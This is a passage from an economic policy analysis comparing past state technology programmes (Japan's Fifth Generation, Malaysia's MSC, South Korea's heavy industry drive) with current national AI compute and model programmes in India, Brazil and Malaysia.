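The New York Times wrote that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. ICOT had around 100 engineers at a time, so with three-year stays some 300 to 400 people could have passed through in eleven years. A figure in the thousands is plausible only if it includes outside members of ICOT's working groups. Judged purely as a training programme, the project cost more than $1 million for each engineer on the staff, far more than a doctorate abroad. Odagiri and colleagues thought the project had spread knowledge well but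 doubted that it could be a model for later ones.

The project also changed research in other countries. Britain's Alvey programme and MCC, an American research consortium, were partly responses to it. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, says that the project changed how European governments organised information technology research, because companies and universities there had previously had very little contact. Much of this benefit from Japan's spending went to its competitors.

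Japan was already rich and could afford the loss. Engineers who left ICOT returned to some of the world's largest electronics companies, where they could apply what they had learned to other products. A middle-income country that trained 300 specialists in an unsuccessful technology would have fewer such employers, and many of the specialists would probably emigrate. The same mistake would do more damage there, even with an identical budget.

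### Malaysia's Multimedia Super Corridor

In 1991, Mahathir set a goal for Malaysia to become a fully developed country by 2020. The Multimedia Super Corridor (MSC) was the digital part of that ambition, a zone south of Kuala Lumpur with a new town, Cyberjaya, and some of the country's best internet connections. Rian Maelzer recalls in *The Big Picture* that Mahathir hoped it would become a kind of Silicon Valley of Asia. The government tried to attract many kinds of companies, without committing to a particular technology, and expected an industry to grow around them.

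The Malaysian government made ten promises to each approved company, known as the Bill of Guarantees. According to the website MSC Malaysia, an approved company could choose between paying no income tax for up to ten years and taking a large tax allowance for its investments. It could be entirely foreign-owned, while other companies in Malaysia faced limits on foreign ownership. It could also hire skilled staff from any country and import multimedia equipment duty-free.

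The government also promised to be a customer through seven "flagship applications" that included smart schools, electronic government, telemedicine and a national identity card with a chip. MSC Malaysia's *Multimedia Super Corridor Malaysia* counts more than 10,000 smart schools. Malaysia has about that many state schools, so the "smart school" label must cover nearly all of them and can't show how much technology any one school uses.

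In 2006 the government extended MSC status to Penang, the centre of Malaysia's electronics industry, and the zone gradually became a nationwide scheme. The agency in charge, originally the Multimedia Development Corporation, is now the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation. In 2022 the government replaced MSC status with Malaysia Digital status. These changes make it difficult to check results against the original plan, because the set of companies the agency measured changed over time.

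### The corridor's results

Malaysiakini's *MSC doing better than what critics say* reported an early defence of the project by the agency's head, Othman Yeop Abdullah, who said it had produced 12,000 knowledge-intensive jobs and about 2 billion ringgit in sales. MSC companies' sales later reached 31.7 billion ringgit in 2011 and 33.5 billion, or about $10 billion, in 2012, according to Digital News Asia's *Malaysia's homegrown players not on fast growth track*.

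Growth in the Multimedia Super Corridor slowed from 16% in 2011 to 5.7% in 2012 and 3% in 2013. Investment in outsourcing centres, where multinationals handle their accounts and customer calls, fell by 59% in 2012. In *MDeC*, the journalist Karamjit Singh (2014) asked the agency's departing chief executive, Badlisham Ghazali, whether the corridor was slowing down. He answered "absolutely not" and called the 2013 result "quality growth", with fewer investments and jobs.

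The agency's export figures give some reason to doubt that quality was improving. MSC companies earned 10.1 billion ringgit from exports in 2011, or 32% of their sales. Exports grew 9% that year while total sales grew 16%, so the export share fell. By comparison, Embraer sold 98% of its output abroad in 1999. Malaysia's animation and digital content industry, which the same agency promotes, sold about $1.8 billion in 2019 but exported only about $0.3 billion. Domestic sales are useful, particularly when they bring software to Malaysian firms that had none, but they are weak evidence that a company can compete with foreign ones.

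Digital News Asia considered the growth of Malaysian-owned companies the real test of the corridor, and found that growth slow. Malaysia also missed its wider goal for 2020, since it is still an upper-middle-income country. Little of that failure can be blamed on the corridor, which was only one part of the economy.

### Hosting and learning

Malaysia's experience shows the difference between hosting a technology and learning it. A country hosts a technology when foreign firms do the work there, and learns it when its own people and firms could carry on without them. Both bring jobs, sales and investment, so readers could not tell them apart from the figures that the corridor's agency usually published. Better signs of learning are how many senior engineers are local, how many leave to start companies, how much the foreign firms buy from local suppliers, and whether local firms can sell abroad.

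The guarantees made it easy for foreign companies to operate in Malaysia but did little to help Malaysians learn from them. A company that could own all of its subsidiary did not need a Malaysian partner, who might have picked up its methods. A company that could hire anywhere had less reason to train Malaysians. Because of the tax exemption, Malaysia also gave up much of the direct gain from hosting these companies and was left with wages, rents and the firms' local purchases. India now offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, twice as long as Malaysia's.

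The guarantees had a sound purpose. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, explains that a government gains bargaining power once a company has built something it can't move, such as a chip factory, because the government can then raise taxes or change the rules. Companies that fear such changes make shorter commitments and transfer less know-how. Credible guarantees can therefore encourage learning as well as investment. They were less necessary for an outsourcing office, which can leave in a few months, so the government had little bargaining power to give up.

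Penang provides the best evidence in the scheme's favour. After 2006, firms there could recruit foreign specialists freely, and the government gave foreign investors research grants. Several firms then moved chip design, research and wafer-making to Malaysia. Malaysian engineers had worked in Penang's factories for decades, so they were better placed to learn from the newcomers. But a shortage of skilled people and weak support from research institutes kept most of the electronics industry from reaching the technological frontier. Taiwan had paid RCA to train its engineers and gave them a laboratory when they came home, whereas Malaysia relied much more on companies to do the training.

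### Technology booms

Malaysia announced its corridor during a telecommunications boom, which the World Bank chapter compares with the boom in which today's AI programmes have begun. American telecommunications companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. A US government report repeated that figure in 1998, and others later traced it to WorldCom, one of the companies building the networks. By 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre-optic lines were in use, and WorldCom was bankrupt. The largest American cloud companies now spend about 2% of GDP on AI, more than double telecommunications' peak share.

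The World Bank attributes these crashes to overinvestment, since the technology worked and demand eventually caught up. Someone who bought unused fibre cheaply in 2002 could still use it ten years later. The Fifth Generation machines had no such later use, and two of them are now in a museum in Tokyo. An AI data centre shares features of both cases. Its building and power lines remain useful if demand is slow to grow, but its chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a government that buys them too early can't simply wait for demand.

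Hosting a foreign company's data centre carries less risk for a government than building its own, because most of the loss falls on the company if demand collapses. A government that built the centre for sovereignty would bear the loss itself and find the project harder to abandon. But a host also loses money if it has paid for power stations or land to attract the company. Malaysia's corridor, which included a new town, shows how much a government may build before it knows which companies will come.

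## Statistical studies: did targeted industries outgrow comparable ones?

The case histories are too few to show how often technology programmes succeed. Statistical studies can cover hundreds of firms, including little-known ones. The obvious test is whether the industries that received the most support in a country did best. Economists ran many such tests in the 1980s and 1990s and generally found that industries with more subsidy or protection tended to be less productive, even in Japan and South Korea. Many economists concluded that industrial policy was useless or harmful.

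### Why a simple comparison misleads

Juhász and colleagues show that these results prove very little. Hospital patients who take the most medicine are the least healthy, because doctors give more medicine to sicker people. A competent government likewise gives the most support to the industries that markets serve worst, and since support rarely removes the whole problem, those industries still trail the rest.

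In their model, an industry's growth is

growth = A × [1 − θ × (1 − s)] − cost of the subsidy

A is the growth the industry could reach if markets worked perfectly, θ (between 0 and 1) is how badly they fail, and s is the share of that failure that the subsidy corrects. The cost rises faster than the subsidy, so even a perfect government would choose an s below 1. The table applies the formula to made-up industries, with A at 10% a year and a cost of 5 × s² percentage points.

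| Government | Industry | Subsidy (s) | Growth without subsidy | Growth with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | Mild market failure (θ = 0.2) | 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Well run | Severe market failure (θ = 0.6) | 0.6 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Captured | Mild market failure, no friends in government | 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Captured | Mild market failure, friends in government | 0.6 | 8.0% | 7.4% |

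Under both governments, the heavily subsidised industry grows more slowly than the other one. But the well-run government raises that industry's growth by 1.8 points, while the captured government lowers it by 0.6. An economist can observe the subsidies and the growth that followed, but not how fast the industry would have grown without them.

Researchers therefore look for industries that got help for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Napoleon's blockade of Britain kept British yarn out of some French regions more than others between 1806 and 1813. Juhász found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their lead after the blockade ended. Finland had to pay its war reparations to the Soviet Union partly in ships, locomotives and cables, which it had little experience of making. Places that got this work later expanded into related industries,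 and children there went further in education. North American shipyards that escaped British competition in the late nineteenth century moved from wood to metal, but there is little sign that they became competitive abroad.

Accidents like these can show whether an industry responds to help, but not whether ministers would choose the right industry, because ministers did not make the choice. Juhász and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence need not persuade either side. A sceptic can accept a good result and still expect real governments to favour their friends, while a supporter can dismiss a bad one because nobody recommends handing out subsidies at random. Juhász and colleagues make one exception, for South Korea in the 1970s, where the government used a full set of modern policy tools for largely non-economic reasons.

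### South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive

In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to take the main responsibility for their own defence, and by early 1971 a third of the American troops in South Korea had left. South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had spent the 1960s building one. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee announced a drive to develop steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, mainly with cheap credit. The drive ended when Park was assassinated in 1979. By then heavy industry's share of manufacturing output had risen from 40% to 56%, and its share of exports from 13% to 37%.

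South Korea's economy was growing by about 10% a year in this period, so it might have moved into heavy industry anyway. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences, which uses growth in the other industries to estimate how much the targeted ones would have grown without the policy. If output quadruples in the targeted industries and doubles in the others, the method attributes only the second doubling to the policy. Lane compiled industry statistics from 1967 to 1986 and took the list of targeted industries from the laws behind the drive, so hindsight couldn't affect which industries counted as targeted.

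Output in the targeted industries rose by more than 100% relative to the others, and output per worker by more than 15%, which suggests that most of the extra production came from employing more people. The targeted industries also became 10 percentage points more likely to have a comparative advantage in world markets, although this took time. Industries that bought from the targeted ones also grew, but those that sold to them gained little. Lane found no sign that the drive had reduced investment in other industries, which would have made the targeted ones look better than they were.

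The method depends on the two groups being alike except for the policy. Foreign lenders didn't expect much of Korean heavy industry. In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked a plan for a steel mill, and the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. But Park's planners considered which industries were within the country's reach and borrowed parts of their plan from Japan's plan for 1958–1968. Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy* also gives the main motive as exports rather than defence, with an export target of $10 billion a year. If officials picked industries that were likely to export well, some of the gap would have opened without the policy. Lane checked for this by comparing Korean industries with the same industries in other countries, and the main results held. Good guesses by the planners are therefore unlikely to explain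 the whole effect, though they may explain some of it.

### What subsidised loans did for firms

Industry statistics don't show which companies got the money. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) identifies them from records in the National Archives of Korea, since firms had to report the details of every foreign loan the government approved. Manufacturers signed 369 such loans between 1973 and 1979, totalling $18.7 billion in 2015 dollars, or 17% of South Korea's 1972 GDP. Only about 9% of the firms in the data ever received one. The state guaranteed the loans, so borrowers paid a real interest rate of about 1%. Firms without them often turned to illegal lenders, who charged 30% to 40% when inflation was 14.5%.

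Officials may have lent to firms that were going to grow anyway. Choi and Levchenko got round this by using the drive's focus on nine areas in the south-east, which were far from the North Korean border and included Park's birthplace. They measured the gap between heavy-industry firms and other firms in those areas, and compared it with the same gap in the rest of the country. This cancels out any advantage that all south-eastern firms shared, such as a nearby port, and any that heavy industry had everywhere.

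The study's most cautious estimate is that doubling a firm's credit added 5.5 percentage points to its sales growth between 1973 and 1982, and another 8.3 points between the early 1980s and the late 2000s. The later gain is only 0.3 points a year, but the average loan lasted six years and the effect was still there decades later. In the long run the subsidised firms were more productive and exported more, though neither gain had appeared by the early 1980s. They didn't raise their prices relative to their costs any more than other firms, so market power probably doesn't explain their growth.

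These estimates are imprecise because a firm's industry and location predict only moderately well whether it got a loan. Choi and Levchenko still found an effect using tests designed for this problem. The estimated long-run effect also depends on the geographical comparison, and is only about a third as large without it. Errors in the loan data may hide part of the effect in the simpler estimate, or officials may have tended to lend to firms with worse prospects than their neighbours.

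### The less favourable view from the factory floor

*The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2021), which examines individual plants within the targeted industries, supports that second explanation. According to Fernandes and Reed, the study found that the subsidies drew workers and capital towards less productive plants, especially new ones, that kept applying for loans. As a result, output per worker was lower than if the same money had gone to more productive plants.

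This is compatible with Lane's result. An industry can double its output relative to others even if officials direct much of the lending to its weaker plants, though better choices would have made it grow more. The studies also cover different periods and firms. Kim, Lee and Shin stop in the mid-1980s, as Lane does, before most of the gains from learning had appeared. Choi and Levchenko follow firms to 2010 but include only those that existed before the drive, so they miss the new entrants, where much of the waste occurred.

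Juhász and colleagues argue that weak plants can still benefit their industry. Many of France's first mechanised cotton mills had badly arranged factory floors, and the builders of later mills learned from those mistakes. A plant-level study would count the early mills as poor investments because it would miss this benefit to the rest of the industry. The same may be true of some of South Korea's new plants, but nobody has shown how many, and the plant-level data would look the same if rivals had learned nothing from them.

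### Where the World Bank's 3% comes from

Fernandes and Reed give two figures that need correcting. They write that the drive made South Korea's GDP 3% larger each year in the long run, and that this far exceeds the cost, which the World Bank's 1993 report put at 2.4% of GDP "in only one year".

The cost estimate is based on the difference between interest on the favoured loans and interest on bank loans. In a more detailed passage of the same 2026 report, Fernandes and Reed put it at about 0.4% of GDP a year, or 2.4% over 1973–79, so the "one year" in their overview seems to be a slip. Even the corrected figure is probably too low, because many firms couldn't borrow from banks at all and cheap credit was worth more to them than the difference in rates. Some borrowers also got into trouble after the 1979 oil crisis, and in 1981 the central bank had to set up a fund to rescue them.

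The benefit comes from Choi and Levchenko's model of the Korean economy, which has two periods, one for the drive and one for everything afterwards. Firms learn by producing, so a firm's productivity in the second period depends on its output in the first:

later productivity = (other causes) × (early output)^ξ

Choi and Levchenko use their own estimates to calculate ξ, the exponent that relates a firm's later productivity to its early output. They find that the long-run effect of credit on sales is 1.43 times the short-run effect, and divide this by 3, a standard figure for how readily buyers switch between firms. The result is about 0.48, which means that a firm that doubles its early output is 39% more productive later. In the model, firms can't borrow enough to expand without the subsidy.

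Choi and Levchenko then run the model without the subsidies. Welfare, the value of households' present and future consumption, is 3.9% lower if the learning lasts for ever and 2.6% lower if it fades. These percentages combine the losses from all years, so they aren't yearly losses of GDP. Of the 3.9%, 1 percentage point is the loss during the drive. The other 2.9 points are a loss of about 1.8% in each later year, multiplied by a weight of 1.62 that stands for all the future years. On these figures, the drive made South Koreans a little under 2% richer in the long run, which is about two months of growth at the rate of the 1970s.

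The model already counts the subsidies as a cost to taxpayers, so comparing its result with the 2.4% counts that cost twice. This understates the drive's net benefit, but other choices favour the drive. Choi and Levchenko assume that manufacturers learn by doing and that farms and services don't, which makes any policy that enlarges manufacturing look better. They also discount the future by 4% a year. If a government with expensive debt used 10% a year, the weight on later years would fall from 1.62 to about 0.32 and the total gain from 3.9% to about 1.6%.

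The 3% estimate is also too uncertain to plan a budget around, though the drive probably did more good than harm. When Choi and Levchenko repeated the calculation on resampled data, the gain ranged from nothing to 8%. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a gain of 7% to 12% and reported that the subsidised firms' suppliers benefited too. The later version leaves such spillovers out of the main estimate because they didn't hold up in every check.

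### China's shipyards

Shipbuilding subsidies did less for the Chinese economy, although China became the world's largest shipbuilder. Until 2013 the government subsidised shipyards' output and investment, and helped new yards to open with quick licences and cheap coastal land. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur studied the results in *Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025). Fernandes and Reed conclude from this study that the economic benefits were much smaller than in South Korea, and that the subsidies were worthwhile only if they brought something harder to price, such as national security.

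Subsidies for new shipyards were the most wasteful, raising sales less per yuan than the other subsidies because they attracted many small, unproductive yards. The government seems to have recognised this, and in 2009 it stopped allowing new yards and concentrated on output and investment at existing ones. The study of South Korea's cheap loans also found poor results among new plants. A government that offers land and fast permits to any company promising a data centre is using the kind of support that worked worst in Chinese shipbuilding.

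Fernandes and Reed cite evidence that subsidies raise productivity more when governments spread them across the firms in an industry than when they back one national champion, which has less reason to improve. Where an industry has room for only one or two producers, foreign competition can give them a similar reason to improve.

### The World Bank changes its mind

The World Bank's 1993 report on East Asia concluded that promoting particular industries "holds little promise for other developing economies". It credited the region's growth to high savings, education, stable prices and a push for exports. It accepted that some targeted policies had worked in north-east Asia, but argued that few other governments could copy them. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword to Fernandes and Reed's report that this advice now has little practical value.

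Fernandes and Reed give three reasons for thinking that more countries can now manage industrial policy. Governments can hire better-educated officials, politics in many countries has become more favourable to development, and economies trade more, so officials can see sooner whether a supported firm is performing well. These are plausible reasons to expect better execution, but not evidence that recent programmes have worked. The 1993 report already treated South Korea as an exception, so a better study of South Korea can't show that other countries would succeed. *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* (2025), an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, asks whether the 1993 report's caution was too much a product of its time.

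Atkinson (2026), in *World Bank, Where's Your Industrial Policy Mea Culpa?*, complains that the Bank has barely changed its position on industrial policy. Gill puts the average gain from industrial policy at only 1% of GDP even under ideal conditions, and the report still tells governments to put education, infrastructure and stable prices first. Atkinson points to Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea and China, which ignored the Bank's advice and prospered. But those countries also saved and educated their people on a large scale, so their success alone can't show how much industrial policy contributed. In the working-paper version of their review, Juhász and colleagues describe this debate as circular, with supporters citing East Asia, opponents citing Latin America and Africa, and each side attributing the other's examples to special circumstances. The estimates for South Korea suggest that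 industrial policy helped but most of the growth had other causes.

### Objections to the new studies

Some critics think South Korea would have done better without the drive. Fernandes and Reed report an argument by Miron and Aldighieri (2021) that the government created the credit shortage by restricting foreign borrowing, and that letting every firm borrow abroad would have produced faster growth. Choi and Levchenko compare the drive with the same closed economy without subsidised loans, so their results don't test this argument. The main reply is that foreign lenders had already refused to finance heavy industry. Allowing firms to borrow abroad might have brought more money to textile and wig makers, but it probably wouldn't have financed a steel mill.

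Another objection is that heavy industry improved more slowly than the rest of manufacturing. Between 1963 and 1979, total factor productivity grew by more than 7% a year in light and medium industries and by 3.3% in heavy ones. This is a fair warning about the short run, and it agrees with Kim, Lee and Shin. But ten of those years came before the drive, and Choi and Levchenko find that subsidised firms became more productive only after 1981. Fernandes and Reed note that two-thirds of the estimated benefit came after the first decade. In a 2026 presentation of their report, they suggest that not "keeping winners long enough" may be a bigger failing of governments than refusing to drop losers. This is hard to reconcile with strict time limits on support. A government also can't tell in year five whether it is funding a slow winner or a loser, even from export sales, because South Korea's subsidised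 firms hadn't begun to export more than others by then.

A more serious problem is that these studies, like the case histories, over-represent programmes that left something behind, and they also depend on good archives and lucky timing. Juhász and colleagues think South Korea's drive was almost certainly exceptional. They cite Blonigen's (2016) study of steel policies in many countries, which found that steel-using industries in developing countries exported less. Lane found the opposite for industries that used South Korea's targeted products. A government that forces its AI firms to use costly local computing power risks lowering their exports, as Brazil did with computer parts.

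Published studies also report failures. A 2018 law in Ecuador gave tax exemptions to new investment in favoured industries but produced neither investment nor jobs. In Uganda, a tax holiday brought in some investment but no lasting growth in sales or employment. These schemes are closer than South Korea's drive to what most middle-income governments offer, and are probably a better guide to what tax breaks achieve by themselves.

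South Korea's method was also unusually cheap, and governments can't easily copy it. Because the state had closed the economy, it could subsidise chosen firms by letting them borrow abroad and import machinery without the usual tariffs. Most countries now let all firms do both, so an equivalent subsidy would have to be a grant or a tax credit paid from the budget. This makes it more important to know whether a programme is worth its cost. Most studies measure only whether sales or exports rose, and enough money will usually raise sales.

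Nearly all of this evidence is about manufacturing. Research programmes are a closer parallel to AI, and the evidence on them is mixed. American research contracts in the Second World War shaped where invention happened for decades, but the lasting effect came entirely from the 5% of places that had been most inventive in 1930. By contrast, the Soviet Union built some of its science towns from nothing in thinly populated areas, and researchers still find higher innovation and wages there. Few governments today could staff a remote laboratory as the Soviet state did, so a country with a weak research base should expect a result closer to the American one.

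The best evidence for software comes from Romania, which exempted qualified computer engineers from tax on their pay. Sales, employment and output per worker rose in the industry, and the exemption gave students a reason to take computing degrees. Fernandes and Reed credit it with helping to make Romania a leading centre for software development. Officials didn't have to choose companies or products, so the scheme needed little administrative capacity. It supported skilled people, whose knowledge keeps its value when the technology changes, whereas South Korea's loans mostly paid for factories.

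## Records of current programmes: what India, Brazil, Malaysia and Kazakhstan have funded and built

Today's national AI programmes are too new to study the way economists have studied South Korea's heavy industry drive. Most began in 2024 or later, and two-thirds of the estimated benefit of the South Korean drive came after its first decade. Budgets, tenders and audits can still show whether a government has done what it announced. Money announced, money spent and machines in use are very different quantities. India announced nearly forty times as much as it had spent by the end of 2025.

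### India: the Mission's money

India's cabinet approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.1 billion at today's rate, and a main target of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the yearly figures in March 2026. The table lists them beside the subsidy total from *Number of Our Users*, a page on the IndiaAI Mission's website.

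| Stage | Billion rupees |
|---|---|
| Cabinet approval for five years | 103.7 |
| Original budgets for the first three financial years | 35.5 |
| The same budgets after cuts during the first two years | 19.7 |
| Subsidy allocated to users of GPUs | 13.3 |
| Spent by 31 December 2025 | 2.8 |

In its first year the Mission spent 192 million rupees, 11% of a budget the government had already cut by two-thirds. According to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026), officials blamed the time needed to set up the institution, consult interested parties and write guidelines, and said work had sped up since. For 2026–27 the ministry asked for 20 billion rupees and got 10 billion. The finance ministry had cut the previous year's budget because spending in the first two quarters was low, so a slow start can cost a programme money it would need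 later.

By 9 February 2026 IndiaAI, the agency in charge, had received 4 billion rupees, or 3.9% of the Mission's $1.1 billion, according to the blog veda.ng, which took the figure from a reply to parliament. The $1.1 billion is therefore not money India has already invested. Low spending isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the Mission's largest component is a subsidy that the government pays as people use GPUs, so the money goes out only after the work has begun. Embraer also started with little money, $1 million, and spent years on small aircraft.

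### India: the pool of chips

The Indian government invites cloud companies to bid to supply GPUs, rather than buying most of them itself. The winners install the chips in their own data centres and rent them out by the hour. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies apply through a website, and the government pays part of the bill. The government agency NeGD (2025) put the total on offer at 34,333 GPUs in May 2025, and *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) put it at 38,231 by March 2026. This is almost four times the original target, and ministers quote it often.

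The IndiaAI Mission's GPU total counts chips that companies have agreed to supply. In June 2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs in that total, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Later figures, which veda.ng takes from an Economic Times report of an IndiaAI letter to the suppliers, show that companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. The ministry hasn't published these numbers, but an official gave them some support in October 2026, telling Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026) that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

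PIB, the government's press office, gives the advertised price as 65 rupees an hour, or about $0.70. Business Standard reports an average winning bid of about 115 rupees, and a bid of about 140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip suited to training large models. According to veda.ng, the 65-rupee rate applies only to less powerful chips rented by the month. It may instead be an average after subsidy, since taking 40% off 115 rupees leaves 69. Either way, a team training a model on H100s would pay more, about 84 rupees if the government covered 40%.

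Cheap chips may stand idle because the terms don't suit the people who want them. For *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) interviewed executives and researchers who use or advise on the pool. One consultant said a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to fine-tune a model, because the work may not finish in time. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the GPUs are better at running models than at training them, and that an earlier public AI supercomputer had suffered breakdowns. Start-ups mostly want GPUs for inference, to serve customers every day, so they need a price and supply they can count on for years.

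The government plans to respond by buying the GPU time itself. In the next bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will pay the winners for five years of use and allocate the hours to applicants. Business Standard gives example prices of 57 rupees an hour for one Intel chip and 168 for one from AMD. At those prices, buying every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years would cost between 25 billion and 74 billion rupees, or between a quarter and seven-tenths of the Mission's whole budget. This moves the risk of weak demand from the companies and their investors to the state. If the share in use stayed at 22%, the government would pay for about 4.5 hours for each hour used, on chips that lose much of their value during the contract.

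Officials also plan to let the suppliers sell spare GPU time to customers anywhere in the world. Exports pushed Embraer and Taiwan's chip makers to improve, but renting out GPUs is a weaker test. The suppliers, which include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, are Indian, but all the chip makers Business Standard lists are American. An Indian company that wins foreign customers will have shown a useful ability to run a data centre cheaply and reliably, but its engineers will have learned little about chips.

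### India: the model builders

More than 500 teams applied for help to train models, and the government chose 12 in the first two rounds. They include the start-ups Sarvam AI, Soket AI and Gnani AI, the company Tech Mahindra, and BharatGen, a group led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay. By August 2026 the number was 20, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The teams keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, Gnani a speech model and Avataar AI a video generator. The Mission's targets were 15 to 20 models and a capacity of more than 100 billion parameters, so by its own measure this part has gone well, though judging the models' quality requires benchmark tests.

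These few teams receive most of the help. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, found that over 85% of the GPU subsidy had gone to Indian developers of generative models. Subbarao would start by giving language and safety researchers a basic allowance with little paperwork, while a consultant at EY India wants to concentrate the chips on a few strong groups because scale matters so much for large models. India has in effect followed the consultant's advice. That may be right for training models, but it leaves less for start-ups that adapt existing ones, and the earlier evidence on Brazil suggests that such work is more likely to last.

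The terms of Sarvam's government support are the best known. According to press reports relayed by veda.ng, Sarvam was to use 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of 2.47 billion rupees, of which the government was to cover 40%. The subsidy took the form of debentures, loans that convert into shares. These could give the state a stake of 1% to 2%, so taxpayers would gain a little if Sarvam succeeded. The reports mention no targets that Sarvam must meet, so the support doesn't seem to be conditional.

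The official statistics are also hard to reconcile with these figures. If all 4,096 chips ran day and night for six months, they would supply about 18 million GPU hours. At 2.47 billion rupees, that is 137 rupees an hour, very close to the H100 price, so the reported deal is at least consistent. But the ministry told parliament in August that it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for all 237 supported projects together, half of what Sarvam alone would use. The subsidy total of 13.3 billion rupees doesn't fit the 9.3 million figure either, since it would buy about 95 million hours even if the government paid the full price of an H100. The 9.3 million probably leaves out the model builders, but ANI's report of the ministry's reply doesn't include that explanation. An outsider therefore can't work out how much computing the Mission has paid for.

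India's spending is also lopsided, which Singh and Sengupta's equation penalises. The Mission plans to spend over 40% of its budget on compute and 2 billion rupees, or 1.9%, on its shared data platform, AIKosh. Subbarao told Singh that a huge stock of H100s wouldn't help a country with too little text in its own languages. AIKosh does publish usage figures. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, which is low for a country with as many programmers as India.

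Singh and Sengupta also warn that India has no coordinated arrangement for retraining, monitoring and correcting models after launch, work that must continue for as long as people use them. They describe the risk as building sovereign inputs without securing sovereign outcomes.

A larger sum may follow. Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reported in September that K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired civil servant, wanted Punjab to get a fair share of a National Frontier AI and Compute Fund of 200 billion rupees, or $2.1 billion. That is nearly twice the Mission's budget and more than seventy times what the Mission had spent by the end of 2025. An agency that has struggled to spend 8 billion rupees in a year may not be ready for a fund of that size. In November the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India was "very focused on" becoming the world's "application capital" and that the government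 was finalising a plan for an Indian GPU (Open Magazine, *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*). Focusing on applications would suit India's record better than a frontier fund or a national GPU.

### Brazil: a plan made largely of credit

Brazil's science ministry presented the national AI plan in July 2024, with a promised 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028. That is more than three times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, though Brazil has only about a seventh of India's population.

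| Budget line | Billion reais | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation in companies | 13.8 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and AI development, including a supercomputer | 5.8 | 25% |
| Better public services | 1.8 | 8% |
| Training | 1.2 | 5% |
| Quick projects and regulation | 0.5 | 2% |

Much of the budget for companies is credit from the national science fund and the state development bank, both of which lent to innovative firms long before the plan. Credit is spent only when a firm wants to borrow, and some firms would have borrowed anyway, so the new money is less than $4 billion. Credit does have an advantage over grants, because a company that has to repay a loan has a reason to choose a project it can sell. Banks and farms can also borrow for needs they understand better than officials do.

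The most ambitious item is the supercomputer, which the Brazilian government said it wanted to be one of the five most powerful in the world. By the end of 2025 it had upgraded an existing machine, Santos Dumont at the national scientific computing laboratory near Rio de Janeiro, to about 19 petaflops, or 19 thousand trillion calculations a second. The world's fifth-fastest computer then ran at about 560 petaflops, some thirty times as fast, and the threshold keeps rising. A top-five ranking is also an odd target for a government that mainly wants useful applications, because the ranking depends on what other countries buy.

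Brazil hasn't repeated the market reserve. In September 2025 the government instead suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment for companies that kept 10% of their capacity for the domestic market and put 2% of the value of their purchases into Brazilian research. It did this through a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress turns it into law. The conditions are modest, but Brazil asked for more in return than Malaysia did when it guaranteed tax holidays to companies in the Multimedia Super Corridor.

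### Malaysia: large data centres and a small office

Malaysia opened its National AI Office in December 2024 with 10 million ringgit, a little over $2 million, to coordinate policy and draft an action plan for 2026 to 2030. By mid-2025 the southern state of Johor had approved about 40 data-centre projects worth roughly 180 billion ringgit, although fewer than half were running. Private companies undertook nearly all of these projects without any national AI programme. Johor has cheap land and power and lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019.

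Few of the companies that own Johor's data centres are Malaysian. The owners include Microsoft, Princeton Digital Group and other companies based in Singapore, and GDS's international business, which began in China. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is among the biggest tenants. The main local exception is the utility group YTL, which built a data centre with Nvidia chips and released a Malay-language model, ILMU, in August 2025. Johor's boom therefore adds a lot of compute in Malaysia but much less that Malaysians control, and in a shortage a Malaysian university would have no better claim on a ByteDance server in Johor than on one in Singapore.

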